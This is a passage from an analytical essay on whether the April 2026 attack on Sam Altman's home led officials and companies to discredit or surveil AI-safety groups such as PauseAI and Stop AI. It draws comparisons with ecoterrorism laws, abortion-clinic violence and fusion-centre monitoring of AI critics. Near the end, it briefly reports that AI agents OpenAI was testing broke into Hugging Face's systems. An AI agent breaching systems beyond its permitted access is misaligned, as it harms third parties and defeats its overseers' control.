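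Prosecutors in both countries won their most prominent cases without the new offences. The American jury convicted the SHAC defendants under the older law, eight months before the 2006 Act existed. In January 2009 a British court sentenced seven SHAC activists to between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, a much older crime. Judge Fisher, dissenting in the American case, thought it would have been much stronger under the 2006 Act, so the gap in American law was real. But both governments could already punish the worst conduct, which raises the question of who else wanted the new laws.

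### Industry lobbying

Businesses with an interest in weakening animal-rights groups were involved from early on. Berman spoke at the House hearing in 2002 on behalf of American restaurant operators and food producers. As its title suggests, his testimony, *Ecoterrorism, Its Connections to Animal-Rights Terrorism, and Their Common Above-Ground Support System* (Berman, 2002), criticised more than the people who set fires. His organisation, the Center for Consumer Freedom, sent another witness to the Senate hearing in 2005, and the Humane Society, a mainstream animal-welfare charity, asked to answer that witness's charges against it. When Inhofe introduced his bill, NAIA, an association that represents people who breed and work with animals, welcomed it for closing a "loophole" that left business partners unprotected.

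The law's scope partly fits this explanation. Lewis had told the committee that the old statute did nothing about environmental extremists, who had set the $22 million fire in San Diego. Congress did not close that gap and strengthened protection only for animal businesses. If legislators had been responding only to the amount of damage, they might have covered housing developments and car dealerships too.

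The difference also has an innocent explanation. Arson was already a serious federal crime, and the agency that investigates it told the senators it had worked on over 100 ELF and ALF cases under existing law. Harassment of an insurer's staff in several states was harder to prosecute. The businesses that lobbied for protection had also been victims of real crimes, and the Act would have been much harder to pass without those crimes. The attacks were probably necessary for these laws but not sufficient. An attack on an AI executive could similarly help companies that already want to weaken their critics.

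### Investigations of peaceful groups

The best evidence that peaceful activists suffered comes from *A Review of the FBI's Investigations of Certain Domestic Advocacy Groups*, which the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published in September 2010 and which covers 2001 to 2006. FBI agents investigated People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and several individuals to find out whether PETA was funding or directing the crimes of the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). The Inspector General found that most of these investigations followed the rules, but that the facts did not justify opening one of them and that agents had kept another open for an unreasonable six years.

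The FBI also investigated Greenpeace members for three years over protests they were planning against two companies in Texas, though it gave little or no reason to suspect a federal crime. It classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism", which put the people involved on a watch list. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010) reported that some members of advocacy groups had ended up on terrorist watch lists because of "factually weak" evidence.

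But only the PETA investigations clearly resulted from a violent fringe. Agents investigated the Greenpeace members over possible trespass and vandalism at their own protests. The FBI also collected information on Catholic pacifists and an anti-war centre in Pittsburgh, neither of which was connected to the ELF. After September 2001 the FBI was watching many kinds of protesters, so it might have investigated some environmentalists even without the arson. The reviewers found no evidence that agents had chosen any of the groups because of their political speech.

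It is harder to tell how many people kept quiet out of fear. The ACLU's *FBI Improperly Spied On Activists, Says Justice Department Inspector General* claimed that the FBI was "chilling political association", but someone who decides not to attend a meeting leaves no record. Courts have been sceptical of challenges to the 2006 Act. In October 2009, according to Georgetown Law, a federal judge in California refused to strike it down as too broad or too vague in a case against activists who had protested outside researchers' homes. The judge later dismissed the indictment because it did not explain clearly enough what crime they were accused of. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Boston dismissed a challenge by five activists, in *Blum v. Holder*, because their fear of prosecution was too speculative. That ruling suggests the legal danger to peaceful protesters was small, though even a small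 danger can frighten people.

### Support for mainstream environmental groups

At the 2005 Senate hearing, Inhofe clearly tried to make mainstream activists guilty by association. He said they had given the two fronts money, members and publicity, and accused PETA of funding the fronts' members and speaking for them. He said he might subpoena PETA's president. When Lautenberg objected that mainstream environmental groups had no relationship with the arsonists, Inhofe insisted that there was "a dollar relationship".

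Other senators defended the mainstream groups. Jeffords said there was no evidence that any of them supported the crimes, and he submitted a letter in which nine organisations, including Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, condemned all violence. Lautenberg compared the accusation to blaming the National Rifle Association for the Oklahoma City bombing because the bomber had been a member. David Vitter, a Republican who called the two fronts terrorists, also said that the hearing was about them and not about the Sierra Club.

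The fringe embarrassed mainstream environmentalists and took up some of their time, but there is little sign that they lost their place in politics because of it. Four years later the House of Representatives passed a major climate bill that many of the same organisations had lobbied for. The bill failed in the Senate, where the debate was mostly about energy prices and jobs. This fits the British surveys that found no turn against climate policy after Just Stop Oil's protests.

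Moros was therefore roughly right that ecoterrorists did little harm to mainstream environmentalism, at least in Congress, but his critics are right that the label lasted. We can't infer from either outcome how many people would have joined or donated without the fires. Membership figures alone couldn't show this either, because they also depend on the economy and on who is president.

### Attacks on abortion providers

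The anti-abortion movement is a harder test because members of its violent fringe killed people. In March 1993 a man shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside a Florida clinic. Fourteen months later President Clinton signed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which makes it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to injure, intimidate or interfere with people who provide or seek reproductive health services.

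The Act also increased the penalties for nonviolent protesters. Thousands of people had blocked clinic doors in the years before the murder. This was already illegal in most places, but under the Act a first offence carried up to six months in federal prison. The murder put pressure on Congress to act, though the blockades were also one of the reasons for the law. Stop AI uses much the same tactic at OpenAI's offices.

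The wider anti-abortion movement still kept its influence. Congress banned one method of abortion in 2003, and in 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had been the movement's main goal for half a century. In January 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act. These outcomes don't show that the killings helped, since the movement might have won sooner without them, but they are evidence against the prediction that a few attacks will permanently discredit a cause.

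### The AI-safety movement's weaker position

Opponents of abortion had the support of churches, millions of voters and most of a political party. The Sierra Club had been lobbying for over a century by 2005, and senators on Inhofe's committee knew what it did. PauseAI has no comparable base, so the credibility chain is more plausible for AI safety than this history alone suggests. But Congress was responding to years of crimes by the ELF and ALF, and a single fire may not change anyone's mind for long.

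These cases support the early links of the repression chain better than the later ones. Officials investigated lawful organisations because of other people's crimes, sometimes on thin evidence. There is much less evidence for the later links, in which peaceful groups lose their money and their ability to campaign. Inhofe boasted that his inquiry had stopped online donations to the ELF and ALF, and Amazon ended an arrangement that paid the ELF commission on book sales, but the ELF and ALF were the violent groups. PETA and Greenpeace kept campaigning throughout.

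Groups with alleged ties to the attackers seem to have attracted much more attention. One of Inhofe's exhibits included an allegation that PETA gave over $70,000 to an ALF member after a fire at a university laboratory. PauseAI's known connection to Daniel Moreno-Gama, who posted on its forum, is far weaker, but the FBI opened one PETA-related case without enough facts to justify any investigation. Promptly condemning violence cannot prevent such an investigation, but it might help in court, where prosecutors used Harper's praise for militant tactics as evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.

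## What happened to AI-safety groups after the April 2026 attack

AI-safety groups had a similar scare five months before the attack on Sam Altman's home. In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared after allegedly assaulting the group's leader and abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI had to decide how publicly to warn people about him, and critics of the movement could cite his case before Daniel Moreno-Gama became publicly known.

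### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

The trouble began on Sunday 16 November with an argument about how to word publicity for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times when Hall refused. Hall said Kirchner apologised the next day but also told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members phoned the police, but the call had no result. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and dealt with the matter privately for a few days.

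On Friday 21 November, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone behind. He was due to speak at a press conference that morning about his coming trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Stop AI alerted the police and the big AI companies, then published a notice that named him, described the alleged assault and warned that he might be a danger to himself or others. It also said the group knew of no specific threat. In *You can't trust violence*, another campaigner recalls phoning AI companies to warn their security teams.

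OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that day and to take off their badges when they left. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) later reported that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". A senior member of OpenAI's security team wrote to staff the same day that there was no sign of an active threat. The police were still looking for Kirchner in early December, Techdirt reported, and he was still missing in mid-April, so his intentions are unknown. The allegations come from former colleagues and callers to the police, and reporters could not reach him for comment.

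Stop AI did most of what a small group could do. It kept Kirchner away from its money and warned the people who might be in danger, even though this brought it terrible publicity. Techdirt still presented the case as a lesson about "doomer rhetoric". PauseAI US said in a statement that it was a separate organisation, and that Kirchner and his co-founder had started Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. Stop AI's public notice ended with a slogan about never pausing and certainly winning, which one reader thought inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that the group's co-founder might hurt them.

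### The groups' statements in April

AI-safety groups responded within days of the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute published *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) on the day of the attack. Its CEO, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the police to hold those responsible to account. The institute had no known connection with the accused.

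PauseAI had more to explain, because Moreno-Gama had posted on its Discord server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* condemned the attack and described the group's dealings with him. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had attended no events and taken part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the news broke, and a moderator began to delete his messages, the usual procedure for a banned user. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might want the messages. Critics could easily have taken a partly deleted record for a cover-up.

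Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had left its forum several months before the attack, after moderators told him that the group banned talk of violence. It also said that it had removed its co-founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the group gave "provocative statements regarding violence" as the reason. The removals came months before the April attack, so they were not a reaction to it.

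Some sympathisers still criticised the statements. Zvi accepted that PauseAI sincerely opposed violence and agreed that nobody is responsible for everyone who posts on a public server. But PauseAI had also presented itself as the peaceful path that prevents such attacks, and he thought such talk risked inflaming the situation for little benefit. He called a statement by Reichstadter "quite bad".

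### What forum rules can prevent

Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages in two years, or roughly one every three weeks, which is very little for a volunteer moderator to judge someone by. According to Goldman, one message, from 3 December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Somebody who wanted more people to write to Congress could have posted the same sentence, though it's easy to read it as a warning knowing what he allegedly did four months later.

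He was more explicit in an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*, where he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. PauseAI's moderators had seen one ambiguous message, Stop AI's one odd question, and the podcast hosts the worst remark. Someone who knew of all three might have been worried, but nothing suggests that anyone did know of them all.

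A ban on talk of violence stops members from encouraging one another, lets a group answer honestly when journalists ask what it tolerates, and shows newcomers what sort of group they have joined. Stop AI's rule seems to have worked as written, since Moreno-Gama said nothing violent on its forum. But it couldn't change what he was thinking, and once he stopped posting, nobody there could talk him out of violence.

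Moderators could report every such question to the police, but a question about the rules is not a threat. When Stop AI's members called the police in November about a man they knew and an assault that one member said he had suffered, the first call had no result. A report about a stranger's question would probably have had even less chance of success.

Groups have much more control over people who work for them. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign a commitment to stay nonviolent and obey the law, checks the signs at its protests for violent words or images, and assigns someone to keep the pavement clear. Holly Elmore, its founder, told Goldman that the accused had posted on the global server, which is separate from her group's organising channels, and had gone no further towards joining. These precautions protect a group from its own volunteers, but not from people who read its posts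 and never apply.

PauseAI also argues that organised, peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone with nobody to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people something else to do. This is plausible but very hard to test, because there is no record of people who would have turned violent but didn't. Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups and allegedly attacked anyway, so any protection they offer is imperfect.

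### The dispute over extinction rhetoric

Critics quickly linked the attack to the movement's rhetoric. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was out of control and that its potential to cause violence no longer seemed hypothetical, according to The Straits Times. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome" of the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

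Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the most detailed case. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when constant warnings of imminent extinction drive someone to extreme action, because young, anxious followers can be radicalised without any explicit call for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time humanity may have. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence in it, but objected that Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

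Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* went further, saying that a belief in coming extinction puts no limit on what a believer may do to prevent it. It said that the groups' condemnations seemed sincere, but that no prominent figure had explained what followers should do if democracy proves too slow. But Yudkowsky had answered this, arguing that violence would be useless however great the danger and that good ends do not justify bad means.

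Safety advocates replied that their critics were applying a double standard. *You can't trust violence* compares the attack with the murders of Democratic legislators in Minnesota and of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, and argues that people generally blamed those on deranged individuals rather than whole movements. This overstates the fairness of American politics a little, since each party often blames the other's rhetoric for an attack. The essay also says that unacceptable risk from AI is "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A commenter who didn't consider the movement dangerous called this a bad defence, because dangerous ideologies also treat their core beliefs as facts.

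In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) argues that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither encouraged nor intended, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he thinks it is still fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, since conscientious people could then choose their words better. On this view, Weiss-Blatt could be right about the cause even if Yudkowsky is not to blame.

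It is hard to tell from one or two cases whether she is right. She relies on Moreno-Gama's posts, which don't show whether he would have attacked someone over another fear if he had never heard of this one. A better test would compare people who had read a lot of such warnings with similar people who hadn't. Even if she is right about this attack, later ones may have other causes. Zvi predicts that over several years, most of the concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with existential risk.

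Wright suggests another possible cause is that people see the rich and powerful blocking any serious discussion of regulation. He cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want stricter AI laws. Wright sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than this in explaining the attack. Mauro Lubrano, the researcher at Bath, similarly said that the Luddites, who were English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He thought it wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of campaign groups. Both explanations are as speculative as Weiss-Blatt's, because they also depend on guesses about what was in an attacker's mind.

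AI executives have also warned of extinction. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled this line after he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* described executives' warnings as partly a sales tactic. An opinion article, RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, claims that Moreno-Gama's manifesto quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on how soon AI will be powerful. The article also says that the FBI has not released the manifesto, so it is unclear which document the article's author had read. If the quotation is genuine, anyone who blames the attack on frightening talk about AI would also have to blame some of the people who build it.

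Zvi proposed a compromise that would let campaigners keep their main argument. He wants them to stop calling people at AI companies murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He thinks they should still be free to say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, because that is a claim about cause and effect. In his last press release, Kirchner said that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved. He could have made the same prediction without the word "murder".

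Changing the wording would satisfy only some critics. Zvi quotes one who said that people must stop promoting the idea that AI will end humanity, however they express it. The debate continued into July, when Abrams (2026) argued for calmer language in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*.

Opponents used the attack against people who had condemned it, as advocates of the credibility argument had predicted in its first step. PauseAI described these opponents as only "a handful of commentators", but one of them, Krishnan, worked in the White House, and such an official has more influence over AI policy than many anonymous accounts. The next step, in which the public and politicians believe the accusation, needs separate evidence.

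### Disagreement inside OpenAI

Advocates had also predicted that staff at AI companies would unite against their critics. Altman welcomed good-faith debate, but in the same statement he suggested that an "incendiary" magazine article about him had made things more dangerous. He later said he regretted using that word.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was less conciliatory. On 14 April he told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas out there has consequences. According to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026), he described "doomers" as people with a very dark view of humanity, but he also mocked people at the opposite extreme, who expect everyone to be painting watercolours in a beach house. He thought OpenAI should do more to explain why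 AI will be good for people.

Two days later Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly disagreed with him. Wolfe called the violence terrible and unjustified, and said a small number of bad actors may have encouraged it. But he thought it was bad for public debate to lump all critics together as doomers and to suggest that they shouldn't express their concerns. He said OpenAI should earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight.

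Wolfe partly changed his mind after reading Lehane's full quotes. He wrote that Lehane had clearly said that OpenAI's communication should be "honest and objective" and that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions, so their disagreement was smaller than it first appeared. When CNN asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to Wolfe's correction.

The episode is still some evidence against the prediction about closing ranks. An OpenAI employee publicly defended the company's critics within a week of an attack on its chief executive. In his correction, he withdrew his reading of Lehane's interview but not his view that critics should be free to speak. The episode doesn't show how OpenAI treats employees who raise concerns internally, or what happened at other companies.

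### Fournes's fear and McAdam's optimism

Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told Duffy that he feared more violence, which could make a diverse and overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. In the same article Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, described the positive radical flank effect, saying that the movement as a whole was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its radical fringe.

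They could both be right, because leverage over companies is different from a good reputation. An AI company might take PauseAI more seriously because it fears what angrier people will do, while voters come to associate PauseAI with firebombs. McAdam knows a great deal about how earlier movements developed, but he was speaking about a week after the attack, before anyone could know how legislators would react. Visibility was already easy to observe, but he gave no example of the leverage.

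The publicity was also mixed. In *Fortune*, Goldman let both groups condemn the attack and explained how they differed, which was better than campaigners had expected. She covered their founders, quarrels and arrests, but not why anyone thinks superintelligence could cause extinction. Duffy covered that idea in part of a sentence. This fits the prediction that coverage of an attack would leave out the arguments, although Wright did use the attack to discuss why AI companies need more regulation.

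The first effects inside the groups were distraction and worry. Sizemore said some Stop AI members were anxious about being associated too closely with the attack. When the attack happened, Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, and she landed to many questions about Altman's house. She said she was "being really smeared", but she expected the effect to fade as people learned more about AI and found it harder to treat all its critics as one group.

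### Meetings, polls, money and allies

If the attack had harmed the movement, politicians might have cancelled their meetings with Elmore that week to avoid it. She complained to Goldman about having to switch between her work in Congress and comments on the attack, but not about cancellations. This is mildly reassuring, though members of Congress might still have sent junior staff or declined the next invitation without giving a reason.

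Not all politicians stopped talking about the dangers of AI. On 15 April, five days after the attack, Fox Business broadcast an interview in which President Trump supported a "kill switch" for AI. The Future of Life Institute published a response the next day. A remark in an interview is much weaker than a law, but it is some evidence against the theory that an attack would make the whole topic politically untouchable.

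Laws change too slowly to be a good measure of harm over a few months. Wright observed in April that there was no meaningful federal regulation of AI, so Congress had little to repeal. Harm would be more likely to show up as a bill losing sponsors, and the evidence would be most convincing if those sponsors mentioned the attack.

Angelo cites what he calls a recent NBC News poll, in which 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. He doesn't say whether NBC did the interviews before or after 10 April, so the poll can't show whether the attack changed opinion. NBC also asked about AI, not the people who campaign against it, and a voter could dislike AI and still consider PauseAI dangerous.

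Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the vast majority of Americans don't want AI to continue on its present course, but the AI-safety movement can't count all of them as supporters it has kept since the attack. Some may care only about jobs or electricity bills. In *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, Karpf distinguishes Yudkowsky's circle from people who go to local meetings about pollution and energy prices. He says the two groups have practically nothing in common except that both are a problem for the AI industry.

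In July, Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp* relayed a report by *Wired* that seven OpenAI employees and one former employee had given money to Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that wants more regulation of AI. The largest gift was $200,000, from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked at OpenAI since 2022. He said he worried that his research on reducing harm from AI would go to waste without rules that hold companies responsible. Some of the gifts may date from before the attack. Still, Cerón Uribe was willing to defend his gift publicly three months after someone tried to set fire to the home of OpenAI's chief executive.

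OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the industry's political fund, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). By 1 October he had told staff that he had no plans to give the second half, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He described the matter as "so much of a distraction", and Yildirim connected his decision to an intense backlash. His donation seems to have become more embarrassing over the summer, whereas we'd expect such donations to become less embarrassing if the attack had made opposition to AI companies disreputable.

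In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) says that grassroots campaign groups are very underfunded compared with other parts of the field. The article is partly an appeal on behalf of friends, since Gates once founded such a group. Gates also describes the shortage as long-standing and doesn't attribute it to the attack. Showing that the attack frightened donors away would require a list of grants from before and after it, and ideally a donor who admitted that the attack was the reason.

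New groups were still forming after the attack. Irreplaceable, which wants to pause AI and put it under public control, launched on 28 August and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Veterans of two climate groups helped start it, and it offered organisers $2,000 a week. These details come from a hostile Protos report, *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, which accuses the campaign of hiding its donors and pretending to be grassroots. The report mentions the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who supported effective altruism, but not the attack on Altman. If the attack had become the standard way to discredit AI-safety campaigners, a writer trying to discredit the campaign by association would probably have mentioned it.

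PauseAI also kept its place in a broad alliance. It had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. On 19 September, the declaration's website still displayed PauseAI's logo alongside those of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. This is weak evidence of continuing goodwill, because leaving a logo up takes no effort. But a union that strongly objected to the association could have asked the organisers to remove PauseAI, or left the list itself.

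A count of PauseAI's members would be harder to interpret than any of this. Anyone can join its Discord server, so a rise in numbers after an attack that put the group in the news could include journalists and opponents. The number of volunteers who sign up and then attend a second event would be a better measure.

### Calls for a slower pace

The best evidence that the attack did not permanently discredit AI-safety groups comes from inside the AI industry. By July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement about the speed of AI development. In September Amodei, who heads one of the largest AI companies, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If the attack had made it shameful to ask AI companies to slow down, he and so many employees would probably not have done so within five months.

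PauseAI had hoped for allies of this kind. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they can't stop, so campaigners should talk to them respectfully.

However, a slower pace is much less than the ban that Stop AI wants, and signing a statement with colleagues is different from supporting a protest group. Slowing AI could have become a more respectable idea while the groups that had promoted it for years lost respect. An employee might prefer a statement by insiders because it avoids any connection with PauseAI. In that case, the signatures would be a good sign for the policy but weak evidence about the groups' standing.

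The signatures and the essay also can't show that the attack did no harm, because people had new reasons to worry that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later described in a technical report. News like that could win support for a slower pace regardless of the attack. For example, if the attack reduced support by three percentage points and the incidents with agents then raised it by ten, anyone who compared March with September would see a rise of seven points and might conclude that the attack was harmless, or even helpful.

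Polls from late April to June would be more useful than later ones, because people had heard about the attack during those months but not about the break-in. But those polls could also reflect reactions to Mythos, a system that could find serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic had announced it only days before the attack, and Zvi guessed that anxiety about it prompted the attack.

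## Government and company monitoring of critics of AI

American police were collecting social media posts by critics of AI at least four months before the attack on Sam Altman's home on 10 April. The argument that violence leads to repression therefore depends on whether officials and companies started or expanded monitoring because of the attack.

Only the monitoring of lawful dissent counts towards the repression chain, such as police keeping a record of residents who complain about a data centre at a town hall. Prosecutors who charge a man with firebombing a house are punishing a crime, as the Future of Life Institute explicitly asked. Police who investigate a man who says he has a rifle and is targeting an executive are trying to prevent one.

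### The Philadelphia bulletin

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an office inside the Philadelphia Police Department, warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. It is one of about 80 fusion centres, which pass intelligence between federal agencies and state and local police. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) made the confidential warning public in June 2026.

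The analysts admitted they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. Their evidence included an unnamed user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some of the users who discussed sabotage or arson were supposedly local.

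It is reasonable to check whether somebody who talks about arson means it, but the analysts also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest. Police can have innocent reasons to want advance notice of a protest, such as closing a road, but they can plan for that without treating the protesters as a sign of terrorism. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, said that local communities had "legitimate, popular political concerns" about the data centres.

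Fusion centres had already issued similar warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because a state security agency had paid a private firm for reports on groups including anti-fracking activists. The Philadelphia analysts were continuing this practice and didn't need an attack on an AI executive to prompt them.

### A thousand pages of warnings

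In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres across the US. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* described them as a growing number of reports that seem to connect hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism.

The new term "anti-tech violent extremism" came from the New York police department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. Its analysts predicted that the "chaotic atmosphere" AI might create over the next five years could lead to large protests, which could turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED noted that the term does not appear in any public report on domestic extremism by the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

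Other documents describe ordinary political activity:

- Several fusion centres kept track of town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres.
- Fusion centres also monitored protests against data centres and the "Tesla Takedown" protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages show the FBI and DHS have a new domestic target*.
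- The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center flagged photography and observation as suspicious, along with the expression of an implied threat, as Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight* reports.

Some of the documents deal with more serious dangers. SITE Intelligence, a private company that monitors extremists online, told fusion centres that conversations on a "neo-Luddite" Discord server had turned violent and that one user had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. According to Tom's Hardware, a fusion centre in western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminals and extremists might target data centres. That is a reasonable concern for an intelligence office, but the warning gives very little indication of who is likely to carry out an attack.

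The New York analysts also pointed to the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme beliefs about AI and alleged links to several murders. They thought LaSota's followers might inspire others. Police arrested LaSota in February 2025, more than a year before the attack on Altman's home. Earlier alleged violence by people preoccupied with AI may therefore have helped to create the new category, which is some support for the repression chain. But the bureau's forecast was about the disruption that AI might cause, so its analysts could have written much the same thing without knowing about LaSota.

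The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other criminal activity that breaks federal law or threatens national security. It didn't address the town halls and had no further comment. The other two agencies that Gizmodo contacted did not reply immediately. The FBI's statement could be true even if the fusion centres collect information about many other people.

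Some headlines exaggerated what the documents prove. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming website, called people who criticise AI the agencies' "new domestic target". The reported extracts show officials monitoring meetings and circulating warnings, which is bad enough if the meetings are lawful, but they don't show the FBI opening a case on somebody for criticising AI. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, made a narrower and better objection when he told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are very unreliable and often describe vague or innocent behaviour. An officer who already thinks of data-centre opponents as potential extremists will probably find more of their behaviour suspicious.

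### Who counts as an anti-technology extremist?

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at Bath who studies anti-technology violence, has influenced how officials think about the subject. Fusion centres across the country circulated an invitation to one of his lectures. In his book, he describes German anarchists, Mexican eco-extremists, the fascists of the Terrorgram Collective and followers of the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski as separate but connected parts of an emerging movement.

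AI-safety campaigners have little in common with Kaczynski. He wanted to bring down industrial society, whereas PauseAI objects only to the most powerful AI systems. A PauseAI supporter can love technology, as many people who worry about superintelligence do. A resident who goes to a budget meeting about her electricity bill has even less in common with him.

An anarchist, a fascist and someone who fears extinction could all try to burn down the same building, so it makes sense for one security team to watch for all of them, whatever their ideology. This is the best defence of the category, but it justifies including only people who threaten a target, not everyone who criticises it.

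Lubrano told WIRED that although violence against technology is unacceptable, "it should not be used as an excuse to securitize AI" and silence people who criticise its direction. He also thinks the Luddites became violent after nobody listened to them. If he is right, officials who respond to an attack by treating lawful critics as suspects could push a few of those critics towards further attacks.

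That is plausible, but one example from the nineteenth century is weak evidence for it. Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked Altman's home even though AI-safety campaigners have been able to meet members of Congress. A supporter of surveillance could also argue that early monitoring stops some people before they act. We would need to compare places where police monitored activists heavily with similar places where they didn't, and nobody has done this for AI.

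### What NSPM-7 orders

President Trump signed a memorandum called NSPM-7 on 25 September 2025, fifteen days after a gunman killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (The White House, 2025), lists Kirk's murder among its reasons, along with the killing of a healthcare executive in 2024, attempts on the lives of Trump and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, riots, and attacks on immigration officers. Trump claimed that attacks on the officers had risen by more than 1,000% but didn't give the underlying numbers.

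He argued that the violence came from organised campaigns rather than isolated people, and that police should intervene before conspiracies lead to violent acts. He attributed it largely to "anti-fascism" and listed beliefs he thought the perpetrators shared, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity. The memorandum does not mention AI or opposition to technology.

Its main orders are:

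- The Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring together the FBI and other agencies, must investigate crimes that involve recruiting or radicalising people for political violence. They must also investigate the funders, officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or assist it.
- The Attorney General must make sure that domestic terrorism priorities cover "politically motivated terrorist acts", with examples that range from assault and threats to trespass and organised doxing, which means publishing people's private details so that others will harass them.
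- The Treasury must trace the money behind political violence and tell banks what to report, while the tax service must make sure that no tax-exempt organisation finances it, even indirectly.
- The Attorney General may recommend that the president designate a group as a "domestic terrorist organization".

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the memorandum creates no new legal authority but signals that the government will use existing laws aggressively. Section 5 requires officials to stay within the law. The last order is also weaker than it sounds, because there is no legal procedure for designating American groups as terrorist organisations. Congress has created one for foreign groups, and giving money to a designated group can be a crime.

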